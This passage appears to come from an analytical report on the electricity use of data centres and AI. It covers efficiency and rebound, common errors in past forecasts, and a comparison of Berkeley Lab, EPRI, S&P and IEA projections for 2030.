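In the US, the rise had already begun. The 2024 Berkeley Lab report estimates that data centers there used a steady 60 TWh or so a year from 2014 to 2016, and that their use nearly tripled to 176 TWh by 2023. Companies had started buying large numbers of servers with AI accelerators, chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for drawing images.

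Shehabi's 2018 model had a term for the extra power GPUs draw, but the team set it to have no effect. Only about 5% of the servers shipped worldwide in 2016 contained a GPU, and there was little data on how companies would use them. This is one reason the lab's 2016 forecast was too low.

A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs has a rated power of 10.2 kW. Shehabi and colleagues estimate from measurements that it averages about 7.9 kW during demanding training work, which is 13 times the maximum draw of a typical two-processor server sold in 2023. They also estimate that electricity use by accelerated servers rose from less than 2 TWh in 2017 to more than 40 TWh in 2023.

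The savings of the previous decade were also harder to repeat with AI servers. Operators put most of them in large, efficient buildings from the start, and training probably keeps them busy most of the time, so there was little to gain from consolidating them. Servers that run finished models are idle more often, and better scheduling could still reduce their electricity use.

AI was only part of the reason the flat period ended. Conventional servers also doubled their electricity use, from about 30 TWh in 2014 to nearly 60 TWh in 2023, which accounts for over 40% of the growth in server electricity. Without accelerated servers and their cooling, US data centres would still have used roughly 120–130 TWh in 2023, twice as much as in 2016.

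The flat period ended partly because customers bought more machines. US server shipments had stayed between 2.8 and 3.4 million a year from the mid-2000s to 2016, then passed 6.5 million in 2022. The maximum draw of a new two-processor server also rose, from 365 W to about 600 W, although the evidence for the later figure is mixed and some industry analysts suggested 1 kW. Idle draw had fallen a lot as a percentage of the maximum, to 36%, but with a 600 W maximum that is 216 W, the same as a server drew at idle in 2010.

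Efficiency also kept improving worldwide. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) cites figures for the years up to 2022 in which data centres' workloads grew by 340% and their electricity use by 20–70%, so electricity per workload fell by roughly 61–73%. If workloads had only doubled, the same efficiency gains would have reduced total electricity use.

The shift towards AI has continued since. Ritchie reports in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh worldwide in 2025. Combined with the IEA's reported growth rates, this means they accounted for nearly three-quarters of that year's increase in data centres' electricity use.

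### Energy per AI task

The IEA reported in 2026 that the energy needed for a given AI task had been falling at least tenfold a year. Better chips can explain only part of this. Google has described one generation of its AI chips as 2.7 times as energy-efficient as the one before, and new generations do not arrive every few months. Most of the improvement must come from software, including smaller models that can do what once required large ones.

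The IEA also found that generating video, reasoning through a problem at length, or working as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. An agent plans a task and carries it out in several steps, often using other software. Ritchie gives the figures behind this comparison. Google reports 0.24 Wh for the median text query to its Gemini model, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has given about 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query. Reasoning and agent tasks use several to tens of watt-hours in the GPUs alone, and the rest of the building could as much as double that. The IEA counts an agent task as only four to six successive calls to the model, so a long programming job could use far more energy.

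A tenfold gain in efficiency can therefore coincide with a large rise in electricity use. A hypothetical service handles a billion text queries a day at 3 Wh each. A year later, every kind of task needs a tenth as much energy, and the number of tasks has tripled, in line with the user growth that major AI companies reported to the IEA. But 5% of the tasks now go to agents, which need 200 times as much energy as a text query.

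| | Tasks per day | Energy per task | Energy per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year, text queries | 1 billion | 3 Wh | 3.0 GWh |
| Second year, text queries | 2.85 billion | 0.3 Wh | 0.9 GWh |
| Second year, agent tasks | 0.15 billion | 60 Wh | 9.0 GWh |

Total use rises from 3.0 to 9.9 GWh a day, but it would fall to 0.9 GWh if all the tasks were text queries. Agent tasks would cancel out that saving if they made up about 1.2% of all tasks.

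Text queries account for little of AI's current electricity use. Ritchie multiplies ten billion queries a day by a generous 1 Wh each and gets 3.65 TWh a year, about 2% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Training is part of the remainder, but some of the largest models reportedly took less than 1 TWh each to train. Ritchie's best guess is that much of the electricity goes to AI built into other products, such as search summaries, advertising, translation and social media feeds. AI companies don't publish a breakdown, so this is hard to check.

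The efficiency figure is less useful for forecasting than it first appears, because it describes a fixed task, while total electricity use depends on what people ask AI to do. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, an IEA presentation, Kauf (2026) argues that, given how fast efficiency is improving, current investment and projected consumption make sense only if companies expect new uses such as agents to grow enormously.

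### Does efficiency cause the growth?

Believers in the Jevons paradox go further and argue that efficiency itself causes electricity use to rise. Economists call the general effect rebound: extra use cancels some of the expected saving. It can be written as a fraction:

rebound = (expected saving − actual saving) ÷ expected saving

*The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) gives an example from earlier research in which efficiency improves by 5% but energy use falls by only 3.5%, because rebound cancels 30% of the expected saving. An improvement still saves some energy as long as rebound stays below 100%. If rebound exceeds 100%, energy use ends up higher than it would have been without the improvement. Economists call this backfire, and the Jevons paradox is the claim that it happens.

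*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) names two conditions for a direct rebound: improved efficiency and demand that responds to price. The size of the rebound also depends on electricity's share of the cost of computing. If that share is *s* and a 1% price cut raises demand by *e*%, the rebound from a small efficiency improvement is *s* × *e*. If electricity is 20% of the cost, backfire, meaning a net increase in electricity use, requires *e* to be above 5, which is an extreme response.

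This supports Koomey's objection that energy is only one cost among several, at least for improvements such as better cooling. The objection is less convincing for chips and software. A program that needs half as many computations also needs half as much time on expensive chips, so nearly the whole cost of running it falls. Backfire then requires only that *e* be above 1, which is much more plausible.

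The flat decade allows a rough test of whether efficiency gains backfired by raising data centres' total electricity use. If they did, data centres would have used less than the actual 205 TWh without those gains. Their electricity use would have grown in proportion to demand, starting from 194 TWh, so demand for computing would have had to grow by less than 6% in eight years. That is very hard to believe of a period in which smartphones and video streaming spread around the world.

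Some rebound probably did occur. Suppose demand would have tripled anyway:

- 194 × 3 = 582 TWh, with no efficiency gains
- 205 × 3 ÷ 6.5 = 95 TWh, with the gains but no extra demand in response
- (205 − 95) ÷ (582 − 95) = 23% rebound

The tripling is invented, and nobody knows the true figure. Shehabi's comparison of 170 TWh with 72 TWh has the same problem. It assumes that companies would have bought just as much computing at the higher cost, so the real saving was probably smaller. The test also leaves out indirect effects, such as the electricity that phones and networks used because online services had become cheap.

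By this test, backfire is harder to rule out after 2016. US data centres' electricity use nearly tripled between 2016 and 2023, so the efficiency gains of those years backfired if use would have grown less without them. That is possible, especially for AI, since many of today's uses would have been too expensive on older chips. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites a finding by Meta that its electricity demand for AI kept growing despite large efficiency gains, because those gains encouraged new uses. This is a company's account of its own experience, and it doesn't show how much electricity Meta would have used without the gains. It does suggest that the gains contributed to the growth in demand.

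Shortages may also make it hard to tell how strong the effect is. The IEA reports that memory chips are scarce and grid connections are slow, so AI companies can't expand as fast as they want. If such a company halves the energy a model needs, it will probably use the spare capacity for more work. Its electricity use will fall only if it runs out of profitable work for the chips or decides to install fewer of them.

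## Which errors of method recur?

Some forecasts of computing's electricity use failed because nobody could have known how fast chips would improve or how quickly AI would spread. Others contained mistakes that a careful reader could have found on the day they came out. A handful of these mistakes keep coming back. They explain much of the spread, from 210 to 7,900 TWh, in the 2030 projections that Kamiya and Coroamă collected. (The 4E programme, through which governments cooperate on energy efficiency under the IEA's auspices, commissioned their review.)

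### Extending a trend too far

The figure of 7,900 TWh comes from Andrae and Edler (2015), in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, a paper by two researchers at the telecoms company Huawei. Their model of data centres needs only three inputs: the amount of data traffic, the electricity used per unit of traffic in 2010, and the rate at which that ratio falls each year. They measured traffic in exabytes (EB), each of which is a billion gigabytes. The worst case works like this:

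- 1,400 EB × 0.142 TWh per EB = 199 TWh in 2010
- 156,000 EB × 0.142 TWh per EB = 22,152 TWh in 2030, with no gain in efficiency
- 22,152 TWh × 0.95²⁰ = 7,940 TWh, if electricity per exabyte falls by 5% a year

In Andrae and Edler's forecast, traffic grows 111-fold and efficiency improves less than threefold, so electricity use grows 40-fold. Most of the traffic growth is based on a forecast by the networking company Cisco, which expected traffic inside and between data centres to grow 23% a year between 2013 and 2018. Andrae and Edler extended that rate for another 12 years.

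Andrae and Edler's best case comes to 1,140 TWh in 2030, with about half as much traffic and efficiency improving by 15% a year until 2021 and 5% a year after that. The efficiency assumption therefore accounts for more of the difference between the two cases than traffic does. Mytton and Ashtine found that Andrae and Edler justified the 5% rate, which applies in every scenario from 2022, by citing online magazine articles about an expected slowdown in chip improvements, but never explained why they chose 5%.

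In fact, electricity use per unit of traffic fell by about 25% a year between 2010 and 2018, since traffic grew 11-fold while consumption rose by 6%. But the formula gives a poor forecast even with the true rate. With the worst case's traffic and a 25% improvement every year, data centres would use about 70 TWh in 2030, a seventh of what they used in 2025. A model is of little use for a 15-year forecast if changing one growth rate can move its answer from 70 to 7,940 TWh.

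Consumption would have to grow by 75% a year for five years to rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to Andrae and Edler's worst case for 2030. It grew by 17% in 2025. Kamiya and Coroamă calculated that consumption would reach 600–800 TWh in 2030 if it kept growing as it has since 2018, and 1,100–1,400 TWh if it grew by 20% a year. The IEA currently projects about 970 TWh, which is between those ranges, so Andrae and Edler's best case may turn out only about a fifth too high. That would be partly luck, because their model has no term for AI, which now causes most of the growth.

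Andrae and Edler called their worst case "exorbitant, however not totally unrealistic" and thought economics would probably prevent it. Andrae also revised the model, and by 2020 he had lowered his expected figure for 2030 from nearly 3,000 TWh to 974 TWh, almost exactly what the IEA projects today. Few people who cite the 2015 paper mention this caveat or the revision.

Another extrapolation could have been caught even sooner. In 2018, Belkhir and Elmeligi increased an estimate for 2008 by 12% a year, reaching 9,550 TWh in 2040. Their figure for 2017 was already 704 TWh, more than three times what Masanet's team later estimated for 2018.

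### Energy per gigabyte

Forecasters were also wrong to extrapolate electricity use from network traffic. A data centre's electricity use depends mainly on how much computing its servers do and how much data they store, and a long calculation may send hardly any data over a network. Even network equipment draws nearly the same power whether it is busy or not.

A hypothetical home router that draws 10 W all day and carries 5 GB uses 0.24 kWh, or 0.048 kWh per gigabyte. If the household then streams a two-hour film in very high resolution, at 7 GB an hour, that ratio implies another 0.67 kWh, nearly three times the router's daily use. The router's actual draw would barely change. Real networks behave similarly. When people began working from home during the Covid pandemic, traffic jumped, but operators such as Telefónica reported no matching rise in electricity use. Ericsson's *Global electricity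 usage of ICT network operators*, which uses data from ten operators in 30 countries, also found that traffic had grown far faster than electricity use.

Electricity use per gigabyte is also hard to estimate. Kamiya and Coroamă compare two early estimates for the internet, 136 kWh per gigabyte in a 2004 study and 0.0064 kWh in a 2011 study. Efficiency gains explain about a factor of ten of this 20,000-fold gap. The rest came from differences in method, including what each study counted. Koomey was the lead author of the 2004 study, which he and his colleagues wrote to rebut Huber and Mills.

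A dispute about video streaming centred on energy per gigabyte. In 2019 newspapers around the world reported that watching half an hour of Netflix emitted 1.6 kg of carbon dioxide, as much as driving almost four miles. The number came from a French think tank that had adapted Andrae and Edler's model. Kamiya (2020), in *Factcheck*, calculated that it implied 6.1 kWh per hour of video and found several errors behind it.

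The simplest error was confusing bits with bytes. The think tank meant to assume a stream of 3 megabits per second, or 1.35 GB an hour, but used 3 megabytes per second, eight times as much. Correcting this brought the estimate down to 0.78 kWh. Kamiya's figure was 0.077 kWh, about a tenth of that, mainly because he used much lower values for networks and data centres. The think tank underestimated the electricity used by viewing devices because it assumed that people watched only on phones and laptops, whereas Netflix reported that 70% of viewing was on televisions.

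The think tank, The Shift Project (2020), replied that a colleague had made the bit-and-byte mistake in an interview and that none of its reports contained it. It said the mistake accounted for 90% of the discrepancy. That is correct as a share of the difference between the two estimates, but the corrected estimate was still four to seven times Kamiya's. The Shift Project also objected that his results varied 32-fold between extreme cases. Those cases were low-resolution video over Wi-Fi and very high-resolution video over a mobile network, so most of the variation reflects different kinds of viewing and is weak evidence of uncertainty in his average.

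Kamiya's first article had made a version of the same error, multiplying gigabytes by the network's energy use per gigabyte. In November 2020 he switched to energy per hour of viewing on the advice of network researchers. This change and newer data cut his estimate of emissions from 82 to 36 g an hour. Some of his inputs still come from Netflix, and outsiders can't inspect the details. Keilbach (2025), in *(Non)Knowing the Environmental Impact of Video Streaming*, argues that such opacity serves the companies' interests.

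### Scaling up AI work

The best-known early estimate of AI's energy use went wrong in a different way. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, tried to cost an automated search that Google had run for a better design of language model. The search trained many candidate models for a total of 979 million steps. Strubell and colleagues knew that a large model called Transformer (big) took 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on a machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, so they calculated:

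- 979 million ÷ 300,000 × 84 hours = about 274,000 hours
- 274,000 hours × 1.515 kW × 1.58 = 656 MWh

The 1.58 is an average power usage effectiveness (PUE). The paper converted the total to 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about five times the lifetime emissions of a car.

Two years later, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), a paper mostly by Google researchers, put the search's emissions at 3.2 tonnes and said the earlier estimate had been 88 times too high. *Primer* (2021), another Google paper on model search, reports that the 3.2 tonnes came from running one TPU v2, a Google chip, for 1,360 days on electricity that emitted 0.431 tonnes per MWh. That implies the search used 7.4 MWh, and the earlier estimate of 656 MWh is 88 times as much. Both estimates assume almost the same emissions per unit of electricity, so the error was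 in the energy figure.

Part of the overestimate was due to hardware. Patterson and colleagues put one training run of Transformer (big) at 316 kWh on P100s in an average US data centre and 40 kWh on TPUs in Google's Iowa data centre, an eightfold difference. The remaining factor of ten or more arose because the search had trained smaller models, while Strubell and colleagues assumed that every step ran at the speed of the large one.

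They had nearly avoided the mistake. Their table has a second row for the same search on TPUs, which uses the smaller model's speed and comes to 32,623 hours, almost the same as Google's figure of 1,360 days, or 32,640 hours. But Google had not published how much power a TPU drew, so they left the energy column blank, and the row for P100s became famous instead. The agreement on hours also lends some outside support to the correction, which otherwise depends on Google's own measurements and was co-written by David So, who had led the search.

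Strubell and colleagues listed the search under the heading "Training one model", which also invited readers to mistake its emissions for those of training an ordinary model. The same table gives 192 pounds of carbon dioxide for training Transformer (big) once and 626,155 pounds for the search. Anyone who made that mistake overstated the emissions by a factor of about 3,300, even without counting the errors Google later corrected.

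Mistakes have also led to underestimates of AI's electricity use. In 2023 Alex de Vries estimated that Nvidia chips made that year would use 5.7–8.9 TWh a year, and that those made in 2027 would use 85–134 TWh a year. Each estimate covers only one year's new chips, but older chips keep running. Kamiya and Coroamă think the IEA mistook these estimates for totals when it projected in January 2024 that AI would use 90 TWh in 2026. Adding up the chips from successive years gives 236–365 TWh for 2027, and AI-focused data centres had already used 155 TWh in 2025.

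### Mixed scopes and rated power

Even people who correct estimates sometimes compare totals that cover different things. Kamiya pointed out that The Shift Project's corrected estimate of 0.78 kWh per hour would mean 94 TWh a year for all Netflix viewing, 200 times the 0.45 TWh that Netflix reported using. But the 94 TWh includes televisions and home internet connections, while Netflix's figure appears to cover only the computers that store and send the video. Kamiya's own estimate of 0.077 kWh per hour gives 9.4 TWh for the same viewing, so by his numbers The Shift Project's estimate was 10 times too high, not 200. Data centres use 5% of that 9.4 TWh, or 0.47 TWh, which is close to Netflix's figure.

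Differences in scope also inflate the disagreement about data centres' total electricity use. In *Extrapolation of data center energy estimates*, Mytton gave a credible range of 196 to 400 TWh for 2020, but only the upper figure includes cryptocurrency mining. Kamiya and Coroamă list the upper estimate as 310–330 TWh without mining, so mining explains 70–90 TWh of the 204 TWh gap.

Confusing rated power with actual draw can make an estimate too high or too low. Kamiya and Coroamă cite a study in which AI hardware at peak load drew only 37–72% of its rated power, so an analyst who used the rating would overstate its electricity use by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. But a chip's rating also leaves out the memory, fans and ordinary processor that the chip needs. Patterson and colleagues measured 271–296 W for a P100 with its share of this equipment, against a rating of 300 W for the chip alone, so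 in that case the two errors nearly cancelled out. Using the 700 W rating of an Nvidia H100 would give too low an estimate, because a server with eight of them averages nearly 1 kW per chip during demanding training.

Kamiya and Coroamă themselves used power ratings to test whether high projections for AI were plausible. Assuming that a 1,000 W chip always draws its full rating, they calculated that using 100 TWh a year would take 11.4 million chips costing over $340 billion. They call this estimate conservative, but it leaves out the rest of the server and the cooling, so running that many chips could use more than 100 TWh.

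The same problem occurs with whole sites. The review's table lists the consultancy BCG's estimate of 60 GW for the world's data centres in 2023 and converts it to 526 TWh, which assumes a constant draw of 60 GW all year. Kamiya and Coroamă's own estimate for that year, 300–380 TWh, implies an average of 34–43 GW. BCG did not publish its method, so readers can't tell whether its 60 GW was capacity or average draw.

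### Figures that lose their source

Data Center Dynamics describes people in the industry who say that data centres use "about two percent" of the world's electricity, or will use 51% by 2030, and who cite newspapers or marketing slides when asked for a source. The 51% comes from Andrae and Edler's worst case, and it also covers phones, televisions, networks and the manufacture of all this equipment. Data centres alone account for about 13% of the world's electricity in that case. Mytton and Ashtine set out to trace such numbers, but their own introduction attributes the 51% to data centres. They also give the highest projection for 2030 as 8,253 TWh, although Andrae and Edler's formula yields 7,940 TWh.

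Percentages are especially easy to distort. Kamiya and Coroamă put Andrae and Edler's worst case at 28% of world electricity, more than twice the share Andrae and Edler give. Kamiya and Coroamă divide by a conventional forecast of 2030 demand, while Andrae and Edler divide by about 61,000 TWh, a total that their own worst case had inflated.

Publication in journals has not stopped bad figures from spreading. *Nature* used Andrae and Edler's projections in a news feature in 2018. By February 2025, other publications had cited their paper nearly 1,500 times and the feature more than 1,000 times. Kamiya and Coroamă found only nine peer-reviewed global estimates published since 2014 and rated five of them low or low to medium in quality.

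To measure how well the field documents its claims, Mytton and Ashtine traced 676 sources behind the 258 estimates in their review, counting a source again if it supported more than one part of a calculation, such as servers and storage. Only 31% of the sources were peer-reviewed, and 38% were reports of other kinds. Web links no longer worked for 11%, and another 10% had citations too vague to follow. Of the publications, 43% relied on IDC's private data and 30% cited Cisco, which tends to redirect old links to its latest release, so readers often can't check an old forecast against the traffic figures it used.

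Relying on the same data also makes agreement between studies weaker evidence that they are right. Mytton and Ashtine trace three much-cited papers that all use IDC's data directly. The first cites the second, which cites the third. An error in IDC's count of servers could affect all three, and their agreement could still be mistaken for independent confirmation.

### Does counting equipment solve the problem?

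The usual remedy is a bottom-up model, but it would have prevented only some of these errors.

| Error | Example | Size of the error | Would counting equipment prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend | Andrae and Edler's worst case for 2030 | About 8 times the IEA's current projection | Only for the next few years |
| Wrong proxy | The Shift Project's corrected figure for streaming | About 10 times too high, by Kamiya's estimate | Yes |
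| Wrong model and hardware | Strubell and colleagues' model search | 88 times too high | Only with details of the work done |
| One year's additions read as a total | AI's use in 2027, from de Vries's figures | Nearly 3 times too low | Yes, if the count includes older machines |
| Mixed scopes | The range of 196–400 TWh | 70–90 TWh of the gap | No |
| Rated power used as actual draw | AI hardware at peak load | Up to 2.7 times too high | No, this takes measurements |
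| Lost source | 51% of world electricity, applied to data centres | About 4 times the original figure | No |

Still, bottom-up counting helps a good deal. For 2023, the bottom-up studies in Kamiya and Coroamă's review range from 210 to 500 TWh and average about 390 TWh. Extrapolations range from under 200 to about 2,000 TWh and average 790 TWh. Kamiya and Coroamă conclude that a study's method is the best guide to its quality, but this is partly circular because method was one of the things they graded. Better evidence comes from their tally of electricity use at 60 large operators, mostly from the companies' own reports. Scaled up to the whole industry, the tally gives 300–380 TWh, much closer to the bottom-up average than to the average for extrapolations.

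A bottom-up model, though, is only as accurate as the private equipment data behind it, as IDC's revised count of US servers showed. Power measurements can also be skewed, as in the many models that take server power from SPECpower, a public set of test results that over-represents efficient machines.

The more serious weakness is that modellers can count only the kinds of machine they know to look for. In 2007 Koomey left hyperscale data centres out of an estimate because they seemed insignificant. By 2018 Shehabi's team expected them to house more than 40% of US servers in 2020, but their model included no effect of AI chips on power use. Masanet's team, using the same kind of model, projected in 2020 that the world's data centres would use about 210 TWh in 2023 if trends continued. That was 30–45% below Kamiya and Coroamă's estimate for the year. The average extrapolation had a larger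 error, at more than twice Kamiya and Coroamă's estimate, but a grid planner who relied on the Masanet team's more careful model would have built too little capacity.

Adding AI chips to the model doesn't remove the uncertainty either. The research firm SemiAnalysis combined chip shipments with satellite images and data on more than 3,000 sites, and Kamiya and Coroamă gave its work a high grade. Its projections for 2030 still ranged from 725 to 2,100 TWh, because nobody knows how many more machines companies will order.

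Operators' own electricity totals can show the effect of a new kind of workload that modellers have missed. Company-wide use at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta rose from about 35 TWh in 2018 to more than 110 TWh in 2023. Anyone could have found this increase by adding up the companies' annual reports, without knowing which chips caused it. But the reports come out after the year has ended, and Amazon's figures include its warehouses.

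## How much electricity do data centres use now, and what do projections for 2030 assume?

Nobody meters all the data centres in the United States together, so every national total is an estimate. The best-documented recent one comes from a June 2026 Berkeley Lab report funded by the US Department of Energy. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Their central projection for 2030, the reference case, is 649 TWh, or 11.8%, with a full range of 521 to 843 TWh.

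The 2024 figure comes from the same model as the 2030 figure, so it can change when the assumptions do. The lab's previous report estimated consumption in 2023 at 176 TWh, while the new report's growth rate implies about 168 TWh for that year. The estimate fell mainly because market researchers lowered their count of chips already sold and because the lab now assumes that AI servers are idle more of the time.

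### From chip shipments to electricity

Smith and colleagues use a bottom-up model based on data they buy from IDC on the number of servers and AI chips sold. They assume that AI servers last five years, so in their model the servers shipped in 2025 retire in 2030.

In the reference case, US data centres receive 19 million AI chips in 2030, up from about 7 million in 2024. Nearly three-quarters of the 2024 chips were GPUs, and the rest were custom chips that companies such as Google and Meta design for their own use. Nearly 19 million AI servers are running by 2030. This is close to the number of chips delivered that year because, although a server usually holds several chips, five years' worth of servers are in use at once. These servers use 55% of the 649 TWh total, or about 357 TWh, which implies an average draw of 2.15 kW each. Conventional servers, storage and network equipment use about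 120 TWh, and cooling and power conversion use about 172 TWh.

That last item looks high. Smith and colleagues give a PUE of 1.136 in 2030 for sites with AI equipment and 1.36 for all data centres. If the AI servers have a PUE of 1.136, the other equipment must have a PUE of about 2 to produce the overall average. The national average had already fallen to 1.55 in 2018, when there were hardly any AI servers. Using 1.55 for the other equipment would give a 2030 total of about 590 TWh, so the choice of PUE matters about as much as some of the uncertainties that Smith and colleagues test.

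In the model, consumption grows by 22% in 2025, to about 234 TWh, and by 29% in 2026, to about 302 TWh. Even the 2025 figure is partly a projection, because the shipment data ended in the third quarter.

### What happens when an assumption changes

The lab's 2024 report gave only a range. This time Smith and colleagues also changed one or two assumptions at a time:

| Case | What changes | Use in 2030 | Difference |
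|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Nothing | 649 TWh | – |
| Fewer chips | 15% fewer AI chips shipped | 578 TWh | −11% |
| More custom chips | 15% more custom chips shipped | 664 TWh | +2% |
| Shorter life | AI servers last four years | 590 TWh | −9% |
| Busier inference | Inference servers draw more when idle and work more | 782 TWh | +21% |
| All low values together | | 521 TWh | −20% |
| All high values together | | 843 TWh | +30% |

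The largest effect comes from how companies run the machines. Smith and colleagues assume that 80% of AI server power in 2030 goes to inference, with servers 20% utilised, and the rest to training, with servers 80% utilised. An idle server draws 20% of its rated power. The report does not state how much a working server draws, but the lab's earlier measurements of H100 servers suggest about 77%. The average draw can then be worked out:

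- (0.8 × 20%) + (0.2 × 80%) = 32% average utilisation
- (0.32 × 77%) + (0.68 × 20%) = 38% of rated power

In the "busier inference" case, idle draw rises to 30% of rated power and inference utilisation to 30%:

- (0.8 × 30%) + (0.2 × 80%) = 40% average utilisation
- (0.40 × 77%) + (0.60 × 30%) = 49% of rated power

This is 28% more electricity for the same machines, which matches the increase in the lab's own model. Raising idle draw alone would add about 18%, compared with about 12% from raising utilisation alone.

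The evidence for either value is thin. The 20% idle draw comes from measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and a hardware architect at a large chipmaker confirmed it. But other industry experts said that companies may change the factory settings so that servers respond faster, and that idle draw could then reach 50% of rated power. If all AI servers drew that much when idle, the increase over the reference case would be nearly twice as large as in the "busier inference" case, and the total would be about 900 TWh, above the top of the published range. Utilisation is no better established. The previous report assumed 40% for inference, and Smith and colleagues halved it after experts explained that companies install enough servers for the busiest hours and leave many idle the rest of the time. Meter readings from a few commercial inference sites would probably narrow the range more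 than a better count of custom chips.

Busier servers would use more electricity without needing bigger grid connections, since the equipment is the same. The reference case and the "busier inference" case both require 148 GW of interconnection capacity, but average demand rises from 50% of that capacity in the first to 60% in the second.

The range of 521–843 TWh also covers less uncertainty than it seems to. The low end includes a 15% cut in GPU shipments, but the high end includes no increase, even though GPUs are the largest part of the AI market. Smith and colleagues leave out technological breakthroughs, new regulation and power shortages because quantifying them would require speculation. The range therefore shows possible electricity use if current trends continue and the lab has misjudged some of their details.

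### Fewer chips, more revenue

The shipment forecasts are unstable. The lab has bought several editions of IDC's chip data since 2023, and the newer ones cut the number of AI chips expected in 2030 by as much as half. But between the middle and the end of 2025, IDC substantially raised its forecast of revenue from the same chips. Customers now seem likely to buy fewer chips, each more powerful and expensive.

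Part of the cut comes from a change of units. IDC's analysts can't know what chips will look like in 2029, so they count future high-end shipments as equivalents of a recent Nvidia chip, the B300, based on the number and size of the pieces of silicon they contain. This is a sensible basis for an electricity forecast because silicon supply currently limits production and a chip's power draw grows with its area. It also means that half as many chips need not use half as much electricity, since the total stays the same if each chip draws twice the power.

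Custom chips are even harder to count, because their manufacturers rarely publish sales by customer. IDC provides only a world total, and Smith and colleagues assign all of it to the United States. That probably makes the US figure too high, because Google sells computing time on its chips in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Another research firm, Omdia, forecasts many more custom chips than IDC, possibly because it includes some that do no AI work.

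Smith and colleagues project 464 TWh for 2028, in the middle of the range in the lab's previous report. This agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because it results from large changes to the model's components that happened to roughly cancel out. The new model has fewer GPUs and inference servers that run half as hard, but its chips draw more power and it includes custom chips that the old model left out.

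### Why estimates of present use disagree

S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* puts US consumption in 2025 at 366 TWh, 132 TWh more than the 234 TWh in Berkeley Lab's model. The higher figure comes from S&P's research arm, 451 Research, which counts cryptocurrency mines as data centres, while Berkeley Lab excludes them. Lovins cites a Department of Energy estimate that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of US electricity in 2024, or roughly 25–94 TWh, so mining could explain about 20% to 70% of the gap.

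Mining does not seem to be the whole explanation, because two estimates that both include it are at least 100 TWh apart for 2024. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit body funded largely by electricity companies, estimates 177–192 TWh (EPRI, 2026). S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) reports that grid power supplied to data centres rose by 25% in 2025, which would put S&P's total for 2024 at about 293 TWh.

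The rest of the gap may come from the conversion of gigawatts into terawatt-hours. In June 2025, 451 Research forecast 58 GW for the end of that year and 117.1 GW for 2030. S&P's energy totals of 366 TWh for 2025 and 728 TWh for 2030 fit those numbers closely:

- 366 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 42 GW, which is 72% of 58 GW
- 728 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 83 GW, which is 71% of 117.1 GW

The two ratios are so similar that the analysts probably used a fixed load factor of just over 70%, though S&P didn't publish its method with the totals. S&P later put the 2025 figure at 64.4 GW, which comes to 282 TWh at a load factor of 50%. Subtracting 25–94 TWh for mining leaves 188–257 TWh, a range that includes Berkeley Lab's 234 TWh. S&P and Berkeley Lab may therefore roughly agree on how much capacity exists but disagree on how heavily companies use it.

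EPRI's figures support this explanation. *Powering Intelligence* (Blanford, Wilson and colleagues), a summary of EPRI's study, puts the capacity of computing equipment at 35–44 GW in 2024. Multiplying by a PUE of 1.45 gives 51–64 GW for whole sites, and S&P's count for that year works out at 51.5 GW. But EPRI's electricity total implies an average draw of only 20–22 GW, about 40% of the capacity S&P counted.

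The right load factor depends on whether S&P's gigawatts measure contracted capacity or peak draw. If they measure contracted capacity, 70% is too high, since the California figures imply at most 57–60%. If they measure peak draw, the load factor should be around 85%. But 85% of 64.4 GW would be about 480 TWh in a year, nearly as much as the IEA estimates for every data centre in the world. Even after subtracting the highest figure for mining, the United States would account for about four-fifths of the world total. S&P's figure therefore seems more likely to be contracted capacity, which would bring the US total closer to Berkeley Lab's.

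Journalists have the same problem with gigawatts. The Star's *US data-center power use could nearly triple by 2028, DOE-backed report says* (2024) reported that data centres' "annual energy use" could reach 74–132 gigawatts, which is a measure of power. A constant draw at that level would use 648–1,156 TWh a year. At the lab's usual load factor of 50%, the total is 324–578 TWh, which agrees with the article's figure of 6.7–12% of US electricity.

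### Projections for 2030

EPRI starts from construction projects instead of chips. Its researchers sort planned data centres into three groups, depending on how far each has progressed, and assume that different shares will be running by 2030:

| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
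| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

EPRI's scenarios for 2030 range from about 380 to 790 TWh, and EPRI does not say how likely each one is. The totals assume that sites will use more of their capacity than they do now. By EPRI's figures, average draw was at most 63% of computing equipment's capacity in 2024, and in 2030 it is 77% in the low scenario and 68% in the high one. Some of the projected growth therefore comes from heavier use of each gigawatt of capacity rather than from new buildings.

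EPRI and Berkeley Lab also calculate their percentages from different totals. EPRI's 790 TWh is 17% of US electricity, whereas Berkeley Lab's larger figure of 843 TWh is only 15.3%. Berkeley Lab takes its total from a forecast by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. That forecast implies that all other electricity use will grow by 24% between 2024 and 2030. If other use did not grow, the reference case's 649 TWh would be about 14% of the total instead of 11.8%.

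The main projections for 2030 compare as follows:

| Source | Area | Projection for 2030 | Cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2025 | US | About 430 TWh | Excluded |
| EPRI, February 2026 | US | 380–790 TWh | Included |
| Berkeley Lab, June 2026 | US | 649 TWh (521–843) | Excluded |
| S&P, based on its 2025 forecast | US | 728 TWh | Apparently included |
| S&P, April 2026 | US | 183 GW | Included |
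| IEA, April 2026 | World | 950 TWh | Excluded |

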